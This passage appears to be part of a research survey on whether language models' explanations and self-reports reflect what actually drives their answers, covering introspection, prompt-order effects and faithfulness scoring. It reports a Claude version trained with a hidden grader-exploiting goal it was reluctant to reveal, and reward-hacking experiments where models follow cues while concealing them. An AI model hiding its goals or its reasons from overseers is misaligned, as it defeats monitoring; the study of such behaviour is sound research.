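That conclusion doesn't rule out access to internal states. The researchers accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, just as a person can notice a strange feeling without knowing whether a drug or a story caused it. They couldn't run the test on the Claude models. In a separate experiment, Lindsey found that those models could name an inserted concept and still copy the unrelated sentence they were reading, so they didn't simply confuse the concept with the text.

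### Translating activations into words

Researchers can also check a model's self-report against a description drawn from its activations. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists words for the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy data. In their tests, it more reliably found the unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they call the result preliminary. Adam Karvonen and colleagues have developed "activation oracles", language models trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language.

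Such tools can be useful when a model's own account is incomplete. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the systems that graded it. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but researchers found signs of it in the activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on identifying which factors in the context drove a model's decision. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text for some of its monitoring, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

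A description of activations needs the same scrutiny as a self-report. A tool that writes fluent descriptions could guess a likely concept from the topic. Even if the concept is present, it may not have affected the answer, so researchers still have to change the concept and check whether the answer changes. Anthropic researchers did this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

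### What kind of access this is

Models have some access to their own states, because their reports can change when only their activations change, which the prompt can't explain. Nobody has established how this access works, and it may work differently across tasks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the detection of inserted concepts to two groups of components in Gemma. The later group pushes the model to answer "no" by default. The earlier group responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the later group when active. The components that name the concept are mostly separate and sit further on in the network. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) studied a model's access to its own arbitrary preferences and attributed that access to a process it calls attention diffusion.

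Part of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passed a threshold. The program's report would be accurate and would depend on the state it described, but the program would have no representation of that state as its own. Lindsey also lists such a representation among the criteria for introspective awareness, and says the experiments give only indirect evidence of it.

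Deciding whether to trust an explanation doesn't require knowing whether it comes from self-knowledge or guessing, but the mechanism affects which reports are likely to be right. A stored self-description can cover a lasting habit, such as taking risks, but not a factor that mattered in a single case. Simulation can reveal a short answer, and detecting disturbances can reveal that something is unusual. An applicant's religion in a loan file is not unusual, and if it changed the model's decision, none of these mechanisms would obviously reveal that.

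## How the wording and layout of the prompt change the measurement

Tests of a model's reports can give different results depending on how the researcher words and lays out the questions. A *prompt-encoding effect* is a change in the measured choice or report caused by writing the same information differently, for example by changing the order of the options, their labels or the line breaks between them.

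The wording and layout of the prompt that asks for a choice can distort the researcher's estimate of what drives the model. The prompt that asks for a report can likewise distort the statement that the researcher compares with that estimate. Either distortion can make an accurate report look wrong or an inaccurate one look right.

### Choices that change when the options don't

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024, since updated with newer models), Mohammadi asked models to choose between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Meta's Muse Glimmer chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.438. Adding four invisible zero-width spaces after the question raised this to 0.531. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593.

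Random sampling did not cause these switches, because Mohammadi read the probabilities directly from the models. A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, so line breaks and invisible characters are part of its input. Repeating the same prompt won't reveal the problem, because the tokens stay the same.

All four models did respond to the flights' attributes, choosing a flight with a probability above 0.9 whenever it was better on one attribute and no worse on the other. Layout can change which option a model chooses when each has an advantage, and researchers need those choices to estimate attribute weights.

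Ordinary rewording also affects the models' choices. Mohammadi made ten small edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or a comma with a semicolon. For two of the four models, in half of the sixteen versions of the flight question, the edits together influenced the choice more than a $150 price change did. They also changed the effect of price. Raising the cheaper flight's price lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 in the original wording, but by 2.50 after all ten edits. If the model's stated weight for price matched its choices in one wording, it would therefore be too high or too low in the other.

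The order and labels of the options have the best-documented effects. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) gave GPT-4 three random sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. GPT-4 chose whichever option was listed first 63% of the time, and chose the label "B" over "C" 74% of the time. With the most biased prompt, it chose "B" 92% of the time. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the label effect but raised the rate of choosing the first option from 54% to 73%.

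Telling a model about position bias doesn't remove it. GPT-4's preference for the first option hardly changed when Brucks and Toubia told it they had randomised the order. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents still favoured certain positions after being told not to let position influence them.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, calculated the monetary value of being listed first. They raised the price of the first of two matched products until the model chose it only half the time. For models that respond strongly to price, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price. For GPT-4o mini it was worth 14%, and for Amazon's Nova Micro, which barely responds to price, more than 80%.

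The way a prompt expresses a quantity can change a model's choices. GPT-4o valued a percentage the same as the equivalent fraction, and a rating the same as its equivalent on another scale. But it would accept a price about 22% higher for a product described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for one described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Llama 3.3 70B showed no such preference. Replacing numbers with level names such as "medium" and "high" is a bigger change than any of these, because the model must then infer how much the levels differ.

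### A true report scored as false

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much weight a model gives price when choosing between two otherwise similar hotels. Every prompt lists the cheaper hotel first. The model ignores price but favours the hotel listed first, choosing it 69% of the time (a log-odds of 0.8).

A regression that includes price but not position will give price a weight of 0.8, because the language model chooses the cheaper hotel 69% of the time. The researcher will then mark the model wrong if it correctly reports that price did not matter, and right if it falsely claims to prefer cheap hotels.

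Adding position to the regression doesn't help, because the cheaper hotel is always the first one. The choices determine only the sum of the two weights:

**price weight + position weight = 0.8**

Weights of 0.8 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as weights of 0 and 0.8, and more choices of the same kind won't show which pair is right.

The remedy is *counterbalancing*, which here means showing each pair in both orders. When the cheaper hotel comes second, position counts against it:

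**cheaper hotel first: price weight + position weight = 0.8**

**cheaper hotel second: price weight − position weight = −0.8**

Adding the equations gives a price weight of 0, and subtracting them gives a position weight of 0.8. The model's report now counts as correct. The table compares this model with one that gives price some weight.

| Model | Chooses cheaper hotel when first | Chooses cheaper hotel when second | Average | Price weight | Position weight |
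|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores price | 69% | 31% | 50% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gives price some weight | 79% | 43% | 61% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The regression should still include position after counterbalancing. The second model's average of 61% corresponds to a log-odds of about 0.4, so a regression on price alone would underestimate the model's price weight of 0.5.

Labels also need to be swapped, because if the first hotel is always "A", a preference for the letter looks like a preference for the position. Swapping order and labels independently takes four versions of each question, the number that Freedman and Toni used. The order of attributes can also mislead, because if price always comes first, a model that gives the most weight to the first line of a description will seem to prioritise price. Brucks and Toubia crossed five features of the prompt, giving 32 versions. When they took the majority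 answer across all 32, GPT-4 no longer favoured either of the two randomly drawn sets.

### When counterbalancing hides the problem

Averaging over both label orders can make a model that ignores the options look like one with balanced preferences. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas and asked for a single-letter answer to each, swapping the labels in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time, whichever option "B" stood for. It therefore chose each option half the time, as it would have if it had considered both and preferred them equally.

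A regression on such choices would give every attribute a weight of about zero. If the model then said it valued honesty over loyalty, the researcher would score the claim as false, although the choices contained no evidence either way.

Won and colleagues recommend checking, for each question, whether the letter a model chooses most often stays the same when the labels are swapped. In the main data, it stayed the same on 11 of 18 dilemmas for Opus 4.8 and on all 18 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For an indifferent model, it would stay the same by chance on about a third of the dilemmas, so Claude Sonnet 5's 9 of 18 is not clear evidence that it favors a letter.

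The share fell to 22% for both Opus and DeepSeek when the researchers used the developers' own interfaces with reasoning on. A researcher who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore be measuring a preference for a particular letter.

### Format changes that are really content changes

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, report that minor changes in prompt format can often reverse a model's preference. They put 23 general questions to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each in ten paraphrases, and then posed concrete choices that tested the same principles. For each question, they measured the distance between what the model endorsed and what it chose:

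**deviation = |share of concrete choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|**

A model that always endorsed a principle but followed it in 63% of its choices would have a deviation of 0.37. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 and Gemini 0.355. The researchers left Claude out because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

Most of the changes described, however, alter the content of the question rather than its format. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It chose to swerve a car away from five pedestrians when that would hit one other person, but not when it would hit two.

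When another pair of prompts changed the person choosing a date from Peter to Kate, GPT-4.1 then preferred the richer candidate to the more attractive one. It justified this by compatibility and didn't mention gender. This is an ordinary case of an explanation omitting a driver, as also found in hiring and loan decisions. The deviations are good evidence that general statements predict concrete choices poorly, but weak evidence about the effect of layout.

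### Allowing a model not to choose

Claude's neutral answers raise another problem with the prompt's format. A forced choice makes a model pick a side even if it has no preference, and the researcher then treats that pick as evidence of a preference.

*Mind the Gap* measured how much this matters in 24 models. The researchers ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by asking each model which of two values it put first. They then ranked the same values from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas and correlated the two rankings.

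- **Forced choices in both:** the correlation varied widely between models, and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- **Neutral answers allowed only in the questions about values:** it rose for most models, and reached about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- **Neutral answers allowed in both:** it fell to near zero or below for many models.

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains much of this pattern. When a model could answer neutrally, it did so for 48 to 100% of the questions about values, so its remaining answers reflected its stronger preferences, which matched its forced choices better. In the dilemmas, some models hardly ever took a side when they didn't have to, leaving too few choices for a meaningful ranking.

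The answer format also affected whether more capable models seemed more consistent. When only the questions about values allowed neutral answers, the correlation between a model's capability and how well its stated values matched its choices was 0.58. Under the other two arrangements, the correlations were −0.2 and −0.04, neither reliably different from zero. A single figure for this match therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which answers the model could give.

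### Asking for the report

A researcher can ask a model "Why did you choose this hotel?" or "How heavily did you weigh price, size and location?" The first question tests *recall*, because the model has to come up with the factors, while the second tests *recognition*, because the model only has to judge factors the researcher has named. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) uses these terms for what a task demands, without assuming that models have a separate process for each.

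A model can recognise something that it fails to recall, as GPT-3 did when it picked out rules that it could rarely write down. Open questions also tend to elicit whatever comes to mind first. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes this in surveys of sports fans, who may write about long queues and a confusing exit but still rate the day highly. A model that omits a driver from its open answer may still recognise that driver on a list.

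Lists have the opposite weakness. They supply plausible answers, and they can't reveal a driver that isn't on them. In the hotel example, a model that chose whichever option came first couldn't report this by giving weights for price, size and location. List length also matters, because a random guess at the most important attribute is less likely to be right with six attributes than with four. Freedman and Toni also ran a six-attribute version of their test, and the reports again only partly matched the choices.

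Small changes in the wording of a report prompt can have large effects. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested models that take both images and text by withholding one input and asking the model what it would answer if it had both. The prompt included a sentence stating that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Without that sentence, the median share of answers that the models expected to change rose from 10.3% to 32.0% on a dataset of films.

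The researchers tried four alternative wordings on two models. In 52 of 64 comparisons, the models' answers still changed more often than the models had predicted. The finding that these models underestimate the effect of the missing input is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the underestimate depends heavily on one sentence in the prompt. The researchers also avoided yes-or-no questions, because paraphrasing them can sharply shift models' answers.

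### When the request for an explanation changes the decision

Writing an explanation before answering can change a model's answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters about support for affordable housing, with and without an explanation first. The two answers matched 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7% of the time for the three models, though some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

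The kind of explanation requested can also change a model's choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studied choices between risky options. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to those of a perfectly rational decision-maker, while asking for a longer, mathematical one often moved them back. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made similar choices in all conditions, perhaps because they reason before answering even when not asked to explain.

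Asking for a justification can also weaken other encoding effects. In Brucks and Toubia's experiment, GPT-4 chose the first option 68% of the time without this request and 58% of the time with it. The resulting explanation may accurately describe the decision it accompanies, but it is weaker evidence about the decision the model would have made without the request.

Asking for an explanation only after the model has answered keeps the request from affecting the answer, provided that the first prompt doesn't mention it. However, the model can then build a justification around the answer it sees. Asking in a fresh context prevents this, but the model then describes how it would choose in general, not why it made a particular choice. Researchers who need the explanation first can at least run the same questions without asking for one and check how many choices change.

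### Measurement error or real driver

Changing the order of the options can change a model's output, so order counts as a driver. When Brucks and Toubia asked GPT-4 about this effect, it answered that order and labels "will not influence my answer", but their experiment contradicted this. They treat the effect as a statistical bias to average away, not as something a good explanation should mention.

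The two views score the same reports differently. In the hotel example, where the model leans towards the first option and ignores price:

| The model's report | Order is a measurement error | Order is a driver |
|---|---|---|
| "Price did not matter" | Correct | Correct but incomplete |
| "I chose it because it was cheaper" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "I chose it because it came first" | Not scored | Correct |

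In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell original machine learning research from a version with a planted flaw, and they often picked the original when the two were shown in one order but not the other. In those cases, a judge model checked the reasons they gave for the correct choice. Among the more capable models, over 86% of those reasons identified the planted flaw. These are good explanations if the effect of order is treated as an error, but if order counts as a driver, they omit something that determined whether the model got the answer right.

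Which view is appropriate depends on what the report is for. Someone who wants to know what a model generally values should average over orders and labels, because the next user will write the prompt differently. But if a model chose one job application over another because the other came second, an explanation that mentions only qualifications would mislead the rejected applicant.

Requiring models to report every encoding effect would be unreasonable, though, since no useful explanation would mention four invisible spaces. Different ways of measuring influence can even give different answers about which part of a prompt mattered most. Mohammadi divided the credit for Muse Glimmer's flight choice among the 49 pieces of the prompt, based on each piece's average effect when the pieces are added in different orders. The "B." at the end of the answer instruction received the most credit, while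 the prices and travel times together received only 11.2%. But removing the two-hour travel time from the complete prompt changed the log-odds by 2.31, compared with 2.00 for removing that "B."

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating sensitivity to the prompt as a separate source of variation. One way to do this is to use harmless rewordings as a baseline, as Chua and Evans did with their neutral words. The possible orders and labels are few enough to test separately, and researchers can ask a model about them directly.

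Won and colleagues consider an answer an invalid measurement of a preference if it follows only the option's letter, but they consider answers that follow the content valid for the settings that produced them, even if the answers vary between settings. If a model chooses without reasoning and then reports its weights with reasoning switched on, a mismatch may mean only that it weighs the options differently when it reasons.

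## Who decides whether a factor was mentioned, and how it is counted

Once researchers know that a factor changed an answer, someone has to decide whether the model's text mentions that factor. Researchers use different rules for this, so the same transcripts can produce very different rates, and they often call all of these rates "faithfulness".

### What counts as a mention

Suppose a model switches its answer from A to B because of a professor's opinion, but writes, "The professor's choice isn't relevant here. Having checked every option, I choose B." Three published rules score this response differently.

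- **The word appears.** Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, insert a word into a question and count it as mentioned if the explanation contains that word or another form of it. The response contains "professor", so it counts.
- **The model cites the factor or dismisses it.** Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues count a factor if the model uses it as a justification, even in other words, or if the model says that it is not a factor. The response counts because it dismisses the professor.
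- **The model says the factor changed its answer.** Chua and Evans ask the judge whether the response suggests that the model would have chosen differently without the cue. The response suggests the opposite, so it doesn't count.

Other responses divide the rules in other ways:

| What the response says | Word appears | Cited or dismissed | Changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The professor chose B. Let me check each option." | Yes | No | No |
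| "The professor's choice isn't relevant here." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "An expert favours B, which supports it." | No | Yes | Borderline |
| "I would have chosen A, but I defer to the professor." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The borderline case is common. Chua and Evans illustrate crediting the cue with a response in which the model works backward from the professor's answer without saying what it would otherwise have chosen.

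Only the rule used by Chua and Evans matches the definition of an articulation as a statement that the factor influenced the output. Counting dismissals makes sense for Arcuschin and colleagues' purpose. They were looking for influences that a reader of the model's reasoning would have no reason to suspect, and a dismissal at least alerts the reader to the factor. Their rule is also generous in counting a concept as cited in a flipped pair if it appears in either response. A model that cites a concept in 10% of responses, independently, would cite it in 19% of pairs.

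### Three rates from the same texts

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the 10,276 reasoning texts from his study of planted hints in three ways to test how much the scoring method matters. A search for 38 keyword patterns found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. When a panel of three language models also voted on the texts that the keywords had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the hint had served as a reason for the answer in 69.7% of the texts, the figure reported in the original study.

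The gap between the panel method and Claude depends heavily on the type of hint:

| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| What the automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

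The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the professor's opinion, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of texts. But because one of them said "yes" 97.3% of the time and the other 53.9%, they would have agreed on 53.7% even if their verdicts were unrelated:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) = 0.06**

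The panel method counted 883 texts as acknowledging the professor's hint when Claude did not, and Claude counted two that the panel method did not. In a typical disputed text, the model mentions the professor's suggestion, analyses the question and reports reaching the same answer. Keywords detect the mention, but Claude treats the analysis as the stated reason.

Young considers both readings defensible, but Claude's is better for judging whether models report what drives their answers. In these cases the model gave a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached the professor's answer independently is probably false. The looser count is useful to someone who only wants to know whether the reasoning reveals that a hint was present.

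The choice of counting method also affects whether models seem to mention respectable influences more often than others. They acknowledge unauthorized access more often than a professor's opinion when Claude does the counting, but less often under the panel method.

Claude isn't always the stricter judge, since it counted more of the metadata hints as mentioned, for example by treating a vague reference to the "expected format" as an allusion to the metadata. The keyword results also call for some caution, because Young's breakdown by hint type implies an overall rate of about 82% for keywords alone, not 74.4%.

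Changing the method can change how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by the panel method, with 98.9%, but seventh by Claude's count, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings correlated at 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

When Chua and Evans tried different prompts for their judge, the absolute rates changed, but they changed similarly for all models and didn't favour the reasoning models. This is compatible with Young's result, because Young compared different methods, while Chua and Evans reworded the instructions for one method. The gap they found between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on the professor cue was also 52 points, while the largest shift between methods for any of Young's models was 31.

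### Checking the judge against people

None of Young's three methods has been compared with human labels, so his results show how far the methods disagree but not which is most accurate. Arcuschin and colleagues did compare language models' labels with human ones. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 responses, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.74. Eight language models then labelled the same responses, and their kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.66 to 0.79. GPT-4.1-mini did better than GPT-5.2-pro, so larger models weren't reliably better.

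GPT-5-mini, the judge used in the search, agreed with people on 84 of the 100 responses. Its published scores imply that it found 33 of the 36 mentions that people identified, but also flagged 13 of the 64 responses in which people saw none. If that false-positive rate held everywhere, a concept that a model never cites would appear to be cited 20% of the time.

But the error rate clearly varies between concepts. By the same judge's count, Claude Sonnet 4 cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of flipped loan decisions, so the false alarm rate for ethnicity in those decisions can't have exceeded 1.7%. The judges tended to overcount concepts such as education and the purpose of a loan, which come up in ordinary reasoning about an application. This overcounting makes the search miss some hidden influences. The search failed to detect six planted preferences, all because the judge mistook legitimate financial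 reasoning for a mention of the preference.

The 30% threshold affects the results less than the judge does. Across 2,247 combinations of concept and model, most concepts were cited either rarely or most of the time, and only 11% were cited between 20 and 40% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 20% would remove about 6% more concepts at the first filter, and raising it to 40% would keep about 5% more.

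A judge can also agree with human labels most of the time and still be poor at detecting mentions. Zaman and Srivastava used gpt-oss-20b to detect mentions of hints, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16 of every 100 texts contained a mention. The judge found five of them and wrongly flagged nine other texts. Labeling every text "no mention" would then have matched the researchers' labels 84% of the time.

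In that example, the judge's overall rate of 14% is close to the true 16%, although most of the mentions it reported are wrong. The overall rate can therefore be usable even when the labels for single texts are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their analyses on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### Why a yes-or-no count rewards long lists

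Even with a perfect judge, a model can raise its articulation rate by mentioning every factor. Precision and F1 scores can correct for this, as can correlation.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel et al., 2024) introduced the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) for cases where the added factor is a single word. It correlates how far an inserted word shifts the model's probabilities with whether the explanation mentions that word. To score well, a model must mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

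In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to say whether a text about a teacher telling students to be quiet in a museum supports or contradicts the statement that the teacher wants the class to enjoy a field trip. It answered "neutral". When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the probability of "contradiction" rose from 0% to 97.2%, and the explanation mentioned the new word. In another example, calling a building "greyish" raised the probability that a man was outdoors from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the explanation mentioned only that he was sweeping the ground.

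Companies often don't release their models' probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues later proposed a simpler version, the Phi-CCT. It records only whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. Suppose the researchers make 1,000 insertions:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | a = 60 | b = 40 | 100 |
| Answer stayed the same | c = 90 | d = 810 | 900 |

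The score is the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables:

**Phi-CCT = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]**

**= (60 × 810 − 40 × 90) ÷ √(100 × 900 × 150 × 850) = 0.42**

The articulation rate uses only the top row and is 60%. If the model wrote longer explanations that mentioned 90 of the 100 influential words and 450 of the 900 others, its articulation rate would rise to 90%, but its Phi-CCT would fall to 0.24. A model that mentioned a random half of the words would score 0. If it mentioned every word, the formula would divide by zero. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, which uses a reward based on this score, treats that case as 0.

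Across the models and prompts that Siegel and colleagues tested, the Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the original CCT, while the articulation rate accounted for 9%.

### What correlation gets wrong

A Phi-CCT score depends on how often the inserted words change the model's answer, which varies with the test as well as the model. The model in the table mentions 60% of influential words and 10% of the others. If those rates stayed the same but half of the insertions changed its answer, its score would be 0.52 instead of 0.42. If only 1.4% did, as happened with Qwen2.5-72B on one dataset, its score would be 0.19. When influential words are rare, mentioning even a modest share of the other words produces more false mentions than true ones, so the score favours short explanations.

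To remove this dependence, Siegel and colleagues ask the same model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plot the share of influential words it mentions against the share of unimportant words it mentions. The area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC, is 0.5 for a model that mentions both kinds of words at the same rate and 1 for a model that separates them perfectly. If the short and long explanations in the example came from one model under two instructions, its F-AUROC would be about 0.8, and the long explanations would no longer lower its score.

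Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models, and larger ones within a family did better on every score. In the simulatability results, by contrast, scores stopped rising beyond a modest model size. But the insertion tests are easier in one respect, because they use common-sense questions, and an inserted word like "exultantly" is an obvious thing to mention if it contradicts the text. A model can therefore get a good correlation by mentioning words that look relevant, even if it can't identify which ones changed its answer. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that on such tasks, an accurate model's plausible and faithful explanations probably don't conflict.

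The word matching also misses synonyms and gives full credit to an explanation that uses the inserted word in a nonsensical argument. The insertions are single adjectives and adverbs, so the scores are weak evidence of whether explanations would mention influences such as an applicant's religion.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. To support this view, they ran two other tests on chains of thought that didn't mention the hint.

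One test replaces the chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was relying on the text. The other test trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its answer changes when it responds without writing any reasoning. Many of the chains of thought passed. With the black-squares hint, 60% of those from Llama 3.2 3B passed the first test. On the second, at least half of that model's testable cases passed for every hint and dataset. Gemma 3 4B did better on the first test than on the second, so the results of these alternative tests also differ from each other.

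The reply is that these tests measure causal faithfulness rather than explanatory faithfulness, a distinction made by Siegel and colleagues. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written reasoning, and explanatory faithfulness means that the text reflects how the model decided. A hint can influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. That chain of thought can pass the three-dots test, because the answer depends on it, even though the reader can't see the hint's influence.

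Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their other method, sampling many responses, might just pick out the occasional honest one. They argue that if honesty were random, extra samples should help about equally for every type of hint, whereas they helped much more with the professor than with black squares. But different base rates could produce the same pattern. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 responses does so is 89%. For the squares, a 0.5% chance per response rises to only 8%.

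Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests are useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence. They rightly object to treating the result as a measure of how accurate the reasoning is as a whole.

### Testing the scores on known cases

To test a faithfulness score, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defined a score's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher.

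Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such pairs by changing what a model treats as true. In one version, Rihanna is a researcher, and in another, she is a lawyer. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A good score should be higher for the faithful explanation, and guessing would pick the right one half the time.

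The researchers tested seven scores on four tasks, including a word-insertion test, simulatability and the three-dots test. Each score often failed to beat the random baseline. Scores on a continuous scale did better than yes-or-no scores, which supports the move towards measuring degrees of influence. But part of that advantage may arise because ties count as failures and yes-or-no scores produce more ties.

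These results are a reason to be cautious about every score, but they don't directly imply errors in articulation rates. In the main experiments, the researchers wrote explanations to fit each belief and changed the beliefs by putting new facts in the prompt. The models were also small, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Sun has since proposed another framework for checking this kind of score on chains of thought.

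### Reading a published rate

Published acknowledgment rates for DeepSeek-R1 include 39%, 59%, 75% and 95%. The last two come from the same texts, scored once by Claude and once by the panel method. To interpret these figures, a reader needs to know which outputs are in the denominator, what counts as a mention, who judged the texts and how well that judge agrees with people. The reader also needs a baseline for how often answers change, or mentions occur, when the factor has no effect.

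| Study | Denominator | What counts | Judge and human check | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Answers that switched to the cued option | Saying the cue changed the answer | GPT-4o; researchers checked some verdicts by hand | Switches after adding neutral words |
| Young | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Mentioning the hint, or relying on it, depending on the method | Three methods; no human labels | The answer without the hint |
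| Arcuschin and colleagues | Pairs of inputs with opposite decisions | Citing or dismissing the concept in either response | GPT-5-mini; κ = 0.67 with people | Flips in the opposite direction |
| Siegel and colleagues | All insertions | The inserted word or a form of it | Automatic word matching | Mentions of words that changed nothing |

Young recommends publishing the judge's full instructions, scoring the same texts with at least two methods, and reporting the range of results. Scoring costs little compared with running the models. Using Claude to judge all 10,276 texts cost $48.99.

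## Whether training makes reports more accurate

Researchers can use any score for a model's reports as a training signal if they know which reports are correct. Plunkett and colleagues knew because they had instilled the preferences themselves, and training on correct reports made their models' reports more accurate. But nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary answer, and training on a plausible one written by a person would only teach the model to imitate that person's explanations.

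To train models to report what drives their outputs, researchers use cases where they know the driver, either because they installed it or because they measured it by changing the input and running the model again. These explanations are known to be correct only for the model that was measured, because a hint that changes Llama's answer may not change Qwen's. They can also become wrong during training, since training may change the model's answers as well as its explanations.

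### Teaching models to admit a cue

When researchers plant the cue that changes a model's answer, they can fairly easily produce correct explanations to train it on. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found questions where a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but its chain of thought didn't credit the cue. They had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning the model had written without the cue, so that it reached the cued answer and gave the cue as the reason. They then trained the model on the edited reasoning for two kinds of cue. On five other kinds, the rate at which the model credited the cue rose from 8% to 43%.

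Next, they rewarded the model for giving the wrong answers that the cues pointed to. This imitates *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its answers are graded. All versions of the model learned to follow the cues almost every time, so what mattered was how often they did so without admitting it:

**undetected share = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − articulation rate)**

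| Training before the flawed reward | Articulation rate before | Articulation rate after | Undetected share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The flawed reward depended only on the final answer, so it didn't directly encourage the model to admit using cues. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already tends to discuss cues finds the rewarded answers by reasoning openly about those cues, and that the reward then strengthens this tendency.

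By the end, the model nearly always followed the cue and nearly always mentioned it, so the 94% doesn't mean it had become good at telling when a cue influenced it. *Balanced accuracy* is a fairer measure. It averages the share of influenced answers where the model credits the cue and the share of uninfluenced answers where it doesn't. Guessing scores 50%. The model scored 68% before the flawed reward, peaked at 77%, and then fell to 57%. Its admissions also became less informative. In many, it said only that there was a hint, without indicating what it would otherwise have answered.

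In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) have a second model read the chain of thought and predict what the first model would answer without the cue. They compare the prediction with the first model's actual answer to that prompt and reward the chain of thought if the two match. A chain of thought therefore loses the reward if it falsely says the cue changed the answer, just as it does if it fails to mention a cue that did. When a chain of thought fails this test, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it.

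In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's donut, and a cue says the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed without attributing its answer to the user's opinion. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before training.

To score the results, Hase and Potts use the G-mean:

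**G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly left alone)**

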